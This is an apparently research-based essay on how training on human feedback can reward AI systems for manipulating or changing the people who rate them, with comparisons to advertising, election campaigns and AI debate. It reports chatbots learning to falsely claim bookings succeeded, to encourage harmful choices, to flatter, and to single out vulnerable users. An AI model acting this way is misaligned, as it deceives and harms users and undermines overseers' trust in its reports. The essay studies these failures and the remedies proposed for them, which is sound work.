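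**Rules that reward influence.** A system trained on real-time reward converts Bob because his later approval outweighs his first objection. Final reward ignores that objection altogether. It favors converting Bob even when the interaction lasts a single step, because the Bob who looks back on that step is already a believer. The appeal of final reward is that people often judge events better in hindsight. Myopic reward removes the incentive to change people for the sake of later reward, but it still rewards influence that works immediately, such as clickbait.

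**Rules that follow a version of a person the AI has not influenced.** Initial reward scores the AI by what people wanted at the start, which can keep them as they were or lead them into a state they hate. When Derek dreams of poetry, he gives high scores to being a poet, so the AI makes him one and keeps him one, although he then scores each step at −10. Natural shifts reward uses the wants people would have developed without the AI. This avoids some of the problem of keeping people as they were, but rules out judging the AI by any improvement it might bring about. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right version of the person, but the whole difficulty is picking it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster is a rule of this kind, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such a state to give the scores.

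**Rules that usually recommend doing nothing.** Constrained real-time reward allows only policies under which the person develops as they would have without the AI. ParetoUD, whose name combines Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability, allows influence if every version of the person agrees that it is no worse than inaction. In symbols, a policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ in Θ

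where EU_θ is the total score that the person in state θ expects to give. The AI then takes a passing policy that no other passing policy beats. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test and would probably often be what the rule recommends. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule is very conservative, and it would indeed leave Diana on her couch. It does allow some influence, though. In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD lets the AI persuade him to aim for three.

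Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the designer knows every version of the person and how each action turns one version into another. A real developer would know far less, so choosing a rule would be even harder.

### When training rewards a lasting change

Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. They also list it under myopic reward, because each answer earns only its own rating. Both comparisons are reasonable. Suppose an answer makes a rater permanently fonder of confident prose, so that the next twenty confident answers get higher ratings. Training credits those ratings to the later answers and gives the first one nothing extra. Training therefore rewards an answer for influencing the rater before the rating, whether or not the influence lasts. A single answer may still change someone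 permanently, but only as a side effect.

When training credits an AI's earlier actions for later approval, it rewards lasting changes in what people want that increase that approval. This can happen when a developer trains an AI on the total score for a whole conversation or course of therapy. It can also happen with recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks or other engagement over time, because that engagement depends partly on how recommendations change users. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call it "user tampering" when a recommender increases engagement by changing its users.

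Repeated data collection is a less obvious way to reward AI systems for changing what people want. David Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases where a learning system changes the data it later receives. If a chatbot's users come to expect praise, the next chatbot will be trained on the ratings of people who expect praise. Within each round, training doesn't reward any answer for causing this change. But suppose a developer gives five versions to different groups of users for six months and builds the next model on the version with the best ratings at the end. That choice favors versions that changed their users in ways that raised ratings, even if the developer trained all five on ratings of single answers.

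Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first once the AI has moved them to the second. If the average score per step can be higher after the move than it could ever be without it, then beyond some horizon every optimal policy makes the move. Persuading the person lowers the score once, but the gain recurs at every later step. Neither Bob nor a real user fits the theorem exactly, since both can change back, but the same tradeoff explains why the optimal policy in Bob's case changes at three steps.

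### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. They repeatedly had it talk to the users, collected the ratings, and trained it to produce more conversations like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones. Other language models played the users, mostly another copy of the same Llama model.

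The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four situations. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drugs or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book something like a flight and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea given the weather. In the third, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, and similar ones appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

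In most of these cases, the chatbot exploits people as they already are. The therapy users wanted encouragement before the chatbot said anything. The conversations about smoking come closest to the cases of Alice and Bob. Users started out undecided, and the chatbot's first answer influenced whether they smoked. If they did, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Training could therefore reward the first answer for its later effect on the user. But Williams and colleagues had written the pleasant experience into the simulation, and they call this setup unrealistic.

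They also tested what happens when few users reward bad advice. In the therapy conversations, they made some users gullible or dependent and had them approve of harmful encouragement, while the rest approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else. It did so even without being told that these users were gullible.

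A hypothetical example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while 30% of vulnerable users approve of sound advice and 90% approve of harmful encouragement. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone sound advice gets 79.0% approval, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 11.6%. A chatbot that gives sound advice to ordinary users and harmful encouragement to vulnerable ones gets 80.2%. A developer who looked only at average approval would see a 1.2-point improvement over giving everyone sound advice.

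Two safeguards worked less well than Williams and colleagues expected. They mixed standard safety examples into each training round, up to 75% of the data, but this hardly reduced the harmful therapy advice. The models still did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could have falsely reassured a developer. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about success and became more likely to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

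The team specified how its simulated users would react, so the experiment shows what training does with such ratings if they occur. It does not show how many real people would reward such answers, or whether a month of such answers would change what those people want. Williams and colleagues argue that the result is concerning if even a small minority of real users rate this way. They also argue from Wen's experiment that real people would be misled in a similar way, but this is less persuasive because Wen's evaluators were judging facts and programs.

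Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they blame on unstable training. Whatever the reason, these experiments provide no evidence that long horizons lead to lasting manipulation, which remains a prediction of the theory. They also point out that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because the conversation reveals something about them.

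### Models and tastes that change together

Some recent work leaves out the planning AI and studies what happens when users' choices train the next model and the model's outputs shape users' next choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeating loop. In each round, the current model produces several outputs, a user picks one, and the company trains the next model on the picks, either alone or mixed with a fixed set of reference data such as real photographs.

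Small advantages compound in such a loop even if tastes never change. Suppose a model draws boats and barns equally often, and users who see one of each pick the boat 55% of the time. If users always choose between two random pictures and the company trains each new model only on the pictures they chose, boats make up 52.5% of the next model's pictures, about 73% after ten rounds and about 89% after twenty. If seeing more boats makes people fonder of them, the 55% rises too, and the share of boats grows faster.

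Wei and colleagues add this second effect by assuming that

w(next) = (1 − β) · w(now) + β · (average features of the new model's outputs)

where w describes what users like and β sets how fast their tastes adapt. They prove that, without reference data, any single kind of output can become permanent. The model produces nothing else, and users' tastes have come to match it. A kind of output that starts with a large enough lead, in both the model's outputs and users' tastes, is certain to end up there. With enough reference data, the loop instead settles on the same outcome wherever it starts.

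They tested this on an image generator with ten classes of picture and simulated users. When the users initially preferred airplanes and the company used no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in twenty rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, the model moved toward cats. When reference images made up 90% of the training data, all ten classes kept nearly equal shares.

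The experiment provides little evidence about changing tastes, however. Tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, and the simulated users favored airplanes from the beginning, so airplanes would probably have taken over even if tastes had stayed fixed. The proof of a single outcome also applies to a much narrower range of conditions than the experiment covered. At the strength of preference used in the main tests, its condition would hold only if model outputs made up less than one part in ten billion of the training data, whereas the stable runs used 10%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds describe a worst case.

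They also assume that all users share one set of tastes, which always drifts toward what the model produces. They cite research showing that biased AI writing assistants shift writers' opinions, which makes some drift plausible. But people also tire of things, and someone who has seen thousands of airplanes may want to see something else. Nobody has measured β for any real platform.

Training does not reward the model in this loop for changing users' tastes, but those tastes still drift toward whatever it already produces. A developer therefore cannot assume that tastes will stay the same just because the training objective ignores them.

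A mismatch between outputs and tastes doesn't prove that tastes have changed, either. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) keeps users' preferences fixed and lets two models train on each other's outputs. Earlier work found that, for an isolated model, giving users' picks a larger share of the training data improves the match between the model and their preferences. Zhang and colleagues show that a larger share can make the match worse when models train on each other.

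### Remedies built into the objective

The simplest remedy is a shorter horizon. An AI that maximizes Bob's approval over two steps doesn't try to change what he wants, and training in five-step episodes can't teach an AI to carry out a ten-step manipulation. But a short horizon also rules out help that takes longer, such as teaching someone a difficult concept, and it doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait pleases a user now but makes the user distrust every later recommendation. An AI that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

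A longer horizon can also create problems. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influencing a person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. The AI has to commit to one course at the start. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of six to fifteen steps. A recommender that stops using clickbait when its developer lengthens the horizon might therefore start building addictive habits in its users.

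Another approach, which Micah Carroll and others proposed for recommender systems in 2022, is to penalize the AI for shifting people's preferences. This requires estimating how preferences would have developed without the system, but a recommender has no obvious neutral default. It could show an empty page, the newest posts or the most popular ones, and each would lead to different tastes. The penalty also applies to changes people would welcome, such as a language tutor getting its pupils interested in Portuguese novels. A small penalty may be too weak to stop manipulation, while a large one leaves little that the AI can do.

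Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives, which give the AI no credit for reward gained by changing the person. In Bob's case, the developer would score every conspiracy theory at −100, as if the earlier ones had left him unchanged, so converting him would never increase the AI's reward. This removes the incentive to change users, but a recommender may still change them as a side effect of showing them what they click on. The approach is safe only if such side effects are mostly harmless, and Carroll and colleagues note that Farquhar's simulated recommender suggests they often aren't.

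Kanwal and Tran would permit influence up to a limit. They suggest, for example, adding up the conflict between a person's urges, goals and values over the whole interaction, and allowing only policies that keep the total below a set amount. But someone has to choose that amount, and the conflict can't be observed directly. They also suggest requiring that people, as they are at the end of the interaction, not reject how it went. Bob the believer would easily meet that requirement, so only a separate limit on manipulation could protect him.

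The remedy for loops that train on their own outputs is reference data, which costs money to collect. Wei and colleagues work out the cheapest mixture that keeps chosen kinds of output from disappearing. In their image test, they wanted each of four classes to stay above 8% of the output. They assigned those classes invented costs of 25 to 30 per image, compared with 1 for the cheapest class. Their mixture met the target in the final round and cost about 44,000 per round. A mixture with equal shares of every class cost about 66,000 to meet the target and fell short at 41,000. Under their assumption about tastes, whoever picks the four classes also decides what users will come to like.

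## Whether the system learns which influence works

A system can influence the people who steer it without learning which of its efforts worked. A bakery that runs a radio jingle, sponsors a football team and repaints its van may sell more bread, but its owner won't know which of the three to repeat. Selection for influence happens only when a system keeps the efforts that raised its signal and drops the others.

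Plant and animal breeders have a formula for how much one round of such selection achieves, and it works for advertisements and chatbot answers too:

gain = i · r · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the options' true effects, which is roughly how much they differ, and r is the correlation between the measured and true effects. The value of i depends on the number of options. If the effects follow a bell curve, i is about 0.56 for picking the better of two and 1.54 for picking the best of ten. If the options hardly differ, or the measurements are mostly noise, the system learns almost nothing no matter how many options it tries.

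### What an advertiser can find out

Advertisers' main difficulty is measuring their returns. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 online experiments by large American retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on the advertisements. Most reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on ad spending was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical advertiser could not tell whether it had lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

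An earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per customer. The retailer earns a margin of 50 cents on each dollar of sales, so to make a 25% return, the campaign has to add 35 cents to the average customer's purchases over two weeks. The average is about $7, but most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. An experiment with 200,000 people would have a 74% chance of failing to distinguish this return from no effect. With two million people, it would succeed about 95% of the time. Telling a 10% return from breaking even is much harder, and the median retail experiment would have to be 61 times larger to do it reliably.

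An advertiser could still learn something. The median standard error of the return in the retail experiments was 26.1 percentage points. Suppose a retailer tests ten campaigns with this precision, and their true returns have a standard deviation of 20 points. Then r is 20/√(20² + 26.1²), or about 0.61, and keeping the campaign with the best result improves the return by about 19 points. But 19% of 14 cents is less than 3 cents of profit, or about 5 cents of sales per customer, less than 1% of what the customer spends. The retailer would also have to run ten experiments, and the median campaign in the study cost $75,000.

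Many firms use a cheaper method that can mislead them. They compare people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't, even though they aimed it at likely buyers. Lewis and Rao quote the president of the measurement company comScore, who called this approach straightforward and used it to report a 300% improvement. When eBay's researchers paused its search advertisements, they found that most people who had been clicking on the paid link after searching for eBay by name would have clicked on the free link instead. A firm that credits its advertising with sales to such people will buy more advertisements that influence hardly anyone.

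These results may not apply to small firms or new products, where a successful advertisement can change sales by much more. But large advertisers like these account for most advertising spending.

### A platform that finds buyers

An advertising platform can measure far more than any one of its customers. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on more than 700,000 Facebook and Instagram campaigns by over 200,000 American advertisers. For a week in April 2022, the researchers kept a random group of each campaign's intended audience from seeing its ads. Each dollar of advertising brought in $3.31 of online sales on average, so an advertiser needed a margin of about 30% to break even. Advertisers who had previously spent less than the median got about $1.50 in sales per dollar, and the others got over $3.

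Tadelis and colleagues found that returns rose with a campaign's age when the advertiser often revised it, for instance by changing the budget or the audience. Campaigns that were rarely or never revised showed no lasting improvement. They conclude that advertisers learn by doing. This is plausible, but advertisers chose whether to revise, and those who did may have been better-run businesses from the start. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and Meta paid the other three under a contract.

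Meta's own software also learns from the behavior of everyone on the platform. When an advertiser wants sales, the software estimates how likely each user is to buy and raises the advertiser's bid for the likeliest buyers. But a person who is likely to buy running shoes may have been about to buy them anyway, as Tadelis and colleagues point out. The software could therefore get better at finding buyers without getting better at persuading them. The advertiser would see more sales reported alongside its advertisements, but the share that the advertisements caused might not grow.

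### Campaigns that experiment

A party learns very little from an election about which of its efforts worked, because the single result reflects everything it did. Lewis and Rao cite research on online political advertising which implies that a campaign would need a sample of about 400,000 people to rule out that a useless advertisement was winning votes at $50 each. Campaigns that want to learn faster have to survey voters.

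Working America's door-to-door canvassing had no detectable average effect late in the 2016 campaign, but the organization used early experiments to find groups of voters it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman report in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* that in one state this added 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. In a Senate race in another state, the experimental targeting produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations. Follow-up studies found that the same groups remained persuadable until Election Day, which makes it less likely that the first results were flukes. But these are the races in which the experiments found persuadable groups, and other races may not have had any.

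What a campaign learns about influencing voters often stops applying as the election approaches, and it may not apply in another state, where the campaign is promoting a different candidate.

Campaigns can also test several advertisements on survey panels and broadcast the best one. The gain depends on how much the advertisements differ, and in the 2016 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, advertisements had similarly small effects under all the conditions examined. Suppose the true effects of ten advertisements have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and each test has a standard error of the same size. Broadcasting the one that tested best would then gain about a third of a point over an average advertisement. That could decide a very close race if the effect lasted until people voted.

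### Ratings attached to single answers

An AI developer learns about each answer separately. When a rater compares two answers side by side, the question, the rater and the moment are the same, and only the answers differ. Each comparison is therefore a small controlled experiment, and raters make thousands of them during ordinary training.

Suppose raters prefer the more confident of two otherwise equally good answers 55% of the time. About 800 comparisons would be enough to detect this preference four times out of five, and the rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT contained almost 200,000 pairs. Training can make confident answers more common even if nobody at the company notices the pattern.

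However, comparing answers can't show whether the winning answer was more useful or only more convincing. Advertisers can separate an advertisement's effect from the product's appeal by using a holdout group that doesn't see the advertisement. Training can select for influence without making this distinction because it favors anything that raises the score. This is how the models trained by Wen and colleagues became more misleading without anyone rewarding deception.

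### Training for persuasion

Some researchers have rewarded AI directly for influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots that tried to persuade them. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The team used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a person's opinion would change. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored as most persuasive.

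For open models, using a reward model to choose among drafts raised the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points. It took a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, making it roughly as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The gain was only 0.63 points for the leading commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more uniform drafts, which gives the reward model less to choose from and corresponds to a smaller σ in the breeders' formula. For the open models, choosing among drafts also worked better than training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which had no significant effect on persuasion.

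The selected replies were also less truthful, with the share of accurate claims falling by 2.22 percentage points among the open models. This is probably because people changed their views more when a chatbot gave them more facts, and the conditions that produced more claims tended to produce more false ones. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have helped, since a large Llama model told to use made-up information became less accurate but no more persuasive. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

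Ordinary training can have a similar effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions seem to be about the same size, so the difference probably comes from the later stages of training. But outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, so the comparison can't show whether users' ratings were responsible.

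*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in typed conversations. The chatbots had no special training in persuasion, only instructions to use the information-heavy strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiments. The people included ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

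| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The team then showed 43 of the debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said in their place, the kind of feedback that advertisers and campaigns lack. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only one point more persuasive, which could be chance. When the team limited the AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed, its lead over them disappeared. So the AI's advantage here seems to come mostly from producing more information, faster, rather than from knowing which arguments work.

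The AI also persuaded people to donate more. After a conversation, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The participants had also volunteered for paid studies and talked about politics for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do unpaid.

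Persuading the public differs from misleading a rater, because a person who changes their mind about a housing policy may have heard good arguments, while a rater who approves a wrong answer has made a mistake. Ordinary chatbots are also not trained on the opinions measured in these experiments, so a shift of 13 points does not directly measure how often raters are fooled. However, people in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and false claims were as closely linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. Raters who reward that feeling and have no time to check the claims would reward false ones as well as true ones.

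### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

When a chatbot carries advertising, the same answer can influence both a purchase and a rating. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) studied this possibility by building personalized advertising into ChatGPT's answers. It argues that such advertising could influence people more than search advertisements do, because people may treat a chatbot as an authority and let it plan for them. For example, a user who asks for general holiday ideas might get a complete itinerary for Japan if the sponsor is a Japanese travel company.

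A company that runs a chatbot can steer what it recommends. In one experiment, researchers gently nudged 23 leading models toward sponsored flights, and most of the models recommended one that cost about twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) followed up by testing ways for users to protect themselves, using twelve models. The most effective was a request of about thirty tokens, which cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in ten open models and to zero in two from OpenAI. That protection depends on the user suspecting a problem. The tests also measure recommendations rather than purchases, and a traveler who sees the price may book another flight.

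A company could measure purchases too, and more easily than a department store can, because many people who ask about flights are about to book one. Suppose 10% of them book a particular flight after a neutral answer and 15% after an answer that recommends it. Testing each answer on about 700 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third of the bookings after the recommendation would be self-produced, and a service with a million such requests could test hundreds of wordings to find ones that raise that share.

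### Survival without measurement

Firms and parties may become good at persuasion without measuring what works. Suppose some firms happen to have effective habits of persuasion, such as a knack for slogans, and outsell their rivals. After enough years, most of the surviving firms will be good persuaders even if none of them knows why. Natural selection gave flowers colors that attract bees in much the same way.

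The breeders' formula applies here too, with survival as the measurement, but survival is a poor measure of skill at persuasion. A firm with good slogans can still fail because of its costs, its product or a recession. Lewis and Rao argue that this kind of selective pressure on advertising is weak, and that similar firms would therefore advertise at very different rates. They found that one online broker spent nearly seven times as much on advertising per dollar of revenue as a rival with the same gross margin. They acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because firms can have good reasons for different strategies. Their argument does fit the finding by Shapiro and colleagues that most established brands lose money on the last advertisements they buy and keep buying them.

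Tadelis and colleagues checked which of their advertisers were still active on Facebook and Instagram eight months later. They grouped the advertisers by how often they revised their campaigns and how much data they collected. Compared with advertisers who revised often and had good data, those with only the data were 82% as likely to still be advertising, those who only revised often were 60% as likely, and those who did neither were 31% as likely. Advertisers with higher returns were more likely to continue in every group except the last, where returns made no difference. This suggests that good persuasion is rewarded mainly where somebody is looking at the results. However, a firm that stops advertising on Facebook has not necessarily closed, and eight months is a short time over which to test an argument about survival.

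Over decades the argument is stronger, especially for broad habits that rivals can copy. Few large soft-drink companies have survived without advertising, and any firm can see that. But selection among parties is very slow. The same two parties have dominated American presidential elections since the Civil War, through about 40 elections, and a party that loses usually changes its leaders but survives. An AI developer that collects new ratings and retrains every week, as some have done, puts its model through more rounds of selection than that in a year.

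## Rival persuaders and evidence the system does not control

A firm, a party or a chatbot can get better at persuasion and still have little effect on the judgments that steer it. Rivals may be pulling the same people in the opposite direction, and for this reason Hayek denied that any single producer determines what people want. People also run into facts that persuasion can't change, such as that a coat lets in the rain.

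### When opposing messages cancel

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames in a 2007 article. A frame is the consideration that a message puts at the center of an issue. They asked people about a proposal to limit a city's growth. Some had read that it would protect open space, some had read that it would harm the economy, and some had read both arguments. Each argument moved opinion when people read it alone, but the effects largely cancelled when they read both.

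The arguments cancelled out because they were about equally persuasive. Chong and Druckman also tested weaker arguments, and found that an argument's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it. They measured strength by how persuasive other people had found the argument, so a strong argument can still be false. When two campaigns are unequal, the result shows which was more persuasive, but the losing side may have had the better case.

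In a 2010 article, Chong and Druckman again found that opposing messages neutralized each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Suppose each side's message at first moves a voter 6 points toward that side and loses half its effect every week. A voter who heard one side two weeks ago and the other this morning is 4.5 points closer to the second side than if they had heard neither.

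Rivals cancel each other's influence only on the questions they disagree about. Suppose one party wants to reduce the budget deficit by raising taxes and the other by cutting spending. Each campaign moves voters 4 points toward its own remedy and 3 points toward the belief that the deficit is urgent. The campaigns cancel out on the remedy, but together they move voters 6 points toward believing the deficit is urgent, and no party has argued against that belief. Rival phone makers dispute whose camera is best, but they all encourage people to replace phones that still work.

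### Debate between AI models

In ordinary RLHF, raters don't usually hear from opposing sides. The same model often writes every answer they compare, as it usually did for InstructGPT. The answers differ partly by chance, and none points out a mistake in another. If the model tends to invent statistics, all the answers may contain invented ones.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed making AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. They assumed that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea on QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. Each question was about a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, and the judge chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The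 AI debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Software marked each passage the debaters quoted as verified if it matched the text exactly.

In a debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Both conditions limited the whole exchange to 900 words, so debate had no advantage in length.

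| Judges | No help | One adviser | Two opposing debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People judging a debate were almost as accurate as readers in an earlier study, who had the full text and scored 89% on similarly hard questions. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. When judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations.

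Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. Each model drafted up to 16 arguments, and another model picked the one most likely to win over the judge. With a lone adviser, AI judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, because the selection helped wrong arguments more than right ones. With two debaters, the judges became more accurate. The debater with the right answer always had an advantage, which grew as both sides became more persuasive. Selecting for approval also misled the evaluators in Wen's experiment, so its effect seems to depend on whether anyone is arguing back.

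A rough comparison of the two experiments suggests that time and verified quotations help judges a good deal, even without an opposing adviser. Wen's evaluators, who had the whole passage but only three minutes, misjudged about 43% of the answers to questions in one version of the experiment before the reinforcement learning. Khan's judges, who had no passage and no strict time limit, were wrong 22% of the time with a lone adviser. The advisers in both experiments were wrong about half the time, but the arguments and the judges differed.

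The quotations may be essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without the software that checks them, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not find out. They also gave the debaters more information than the judges but not more skill at reasoning, and all the models had training that inclined them toward honesty.

Other experiments support debate less strongly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which also used QuALITY, found that judges were right 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when one person advised. When AI models took those roles, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference. One reason was that the AI advisers of the time were bad at arguing for wrong answers, so judges needed less protection from them.

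*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a lone adviser, but it did not significantly beat a judge answering with neither help nor the article. According to the paper, the lone adviser is a weak comparison because it is wrong half the time, which is worse than most real advisers. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten would mislead its users much less often.

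Two experiments with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a lone adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, and no significant change after a lone adviser. However, the lone-adviser group started higher, at 51.3%, and ended at 48.8%, so the two groups finished only about 9 points apart. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the improvement there was not statistically significant.

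Hearing a case for both answers may provide much of the benefit of debate, even if the two sides don't reply to each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment that compared debate with several simpler arrangements. The strongest of these was "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate case for each answer.

Debate also works less well when an AI system is much more capable than its overseer. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other contests between a system and its overseer in 2025. Debate did best for the same gap in skill, but every method worked less often as the gap grew.

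### Competition between AI companies

Competition between companies discourages false claims much less than a debate does. Two chatbots seldom answer the same question for the same person, and neither sees what the other wrote. Chatbot Arena shows two models' answers side by side, but the models don't criticize each other. The model that Wen's team trained on Arena users' votes still became more misleading.

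Companies compete for users, and users tend to stay with the chatbot they like. Suppose a woman shows her plan for a café to two chatbots. One praises the plan, and the other tells her the rent will ruin her. If she can't tell which is right, she has a reason to prefer the first, and the company that runs it gains a customer. If the café fails a year later, she may blame the weather or her landlord rather than the chatbot's advice.

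On the other hand, competition can discourage flattery that people notice. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days, after users complained, and anyone who disliked it could have switched to another company's system. A rival could also win customers by promising blunt answers, much as some newspapers market themselves as more critical than others. This works best with people who know they are being flattered and don't want to be.

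Rival chatbots may also share the same faults. If most raters like long, confident answers, every company that trains on their ratings will tend to build chatbots that give such answers, and a user who switches will get more of them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) applies the idea of an algorithmic monoculture to advice. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when many people rely on one algorithm, they can be worse off as a group, even if the algorithm makes each of them more accurate. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that this depends on how similar different companies' models are and how varied people's questions are. Researchers can measure both, but the essay offers no measurements of its own.

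Competition is likely to offset influence where companies give different answers and users can find out which was right. If they can't, competition favors the model that pleases them most.

### What people can check for themselves

Economists classify the qualities of goods and services by when, if ever, buyers can judge them. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search qualities, such as a dress's style, which a shopper can check before buying, from experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, which show up only in use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer can't judge at reasonable cost even afterwards. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, because a patient who feels well after the operation still doesn't know whether he needed it.

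One product can have all three kinds of quality. A driver can see a car's color in the showroom and learn its fuel consumption on the road, but when a garage replaces the gearbox, he may never know whether the old one would have lasted.

The same division applies to governments and chatbots:

| When people can check | Purchase | Government's record | AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | Color of a coat | How a member of parliament voted | Whether a poem rhymes |
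| By use | Taste of a soup | How long patients wait at the local hospital | Whether a recipe or a program works |
| Rarely or never | Whether a repair was necessary | Whether a tax cut raised growth | Whether different advice would have saved a marriage |

Persuasion wears off sooner when customers can check what they were told. Suppose a shop would sell 400 cans of soup a month without advertising and sells 500 with it, a self-produced share of 20%. The next month the advertising stops, and only 30 of the 100 extra customers liked the soup enough to buy it again. Sales fall to 430 and the share to 7%. If a garage talks 100 drivers into an unnecessary repair, they have no similar way to find out, because their cars run just as well afterwards as before. Darby and Karni concluded that competition doesn't eliminate this kind of fraud, because customers find it too expensive to detect.

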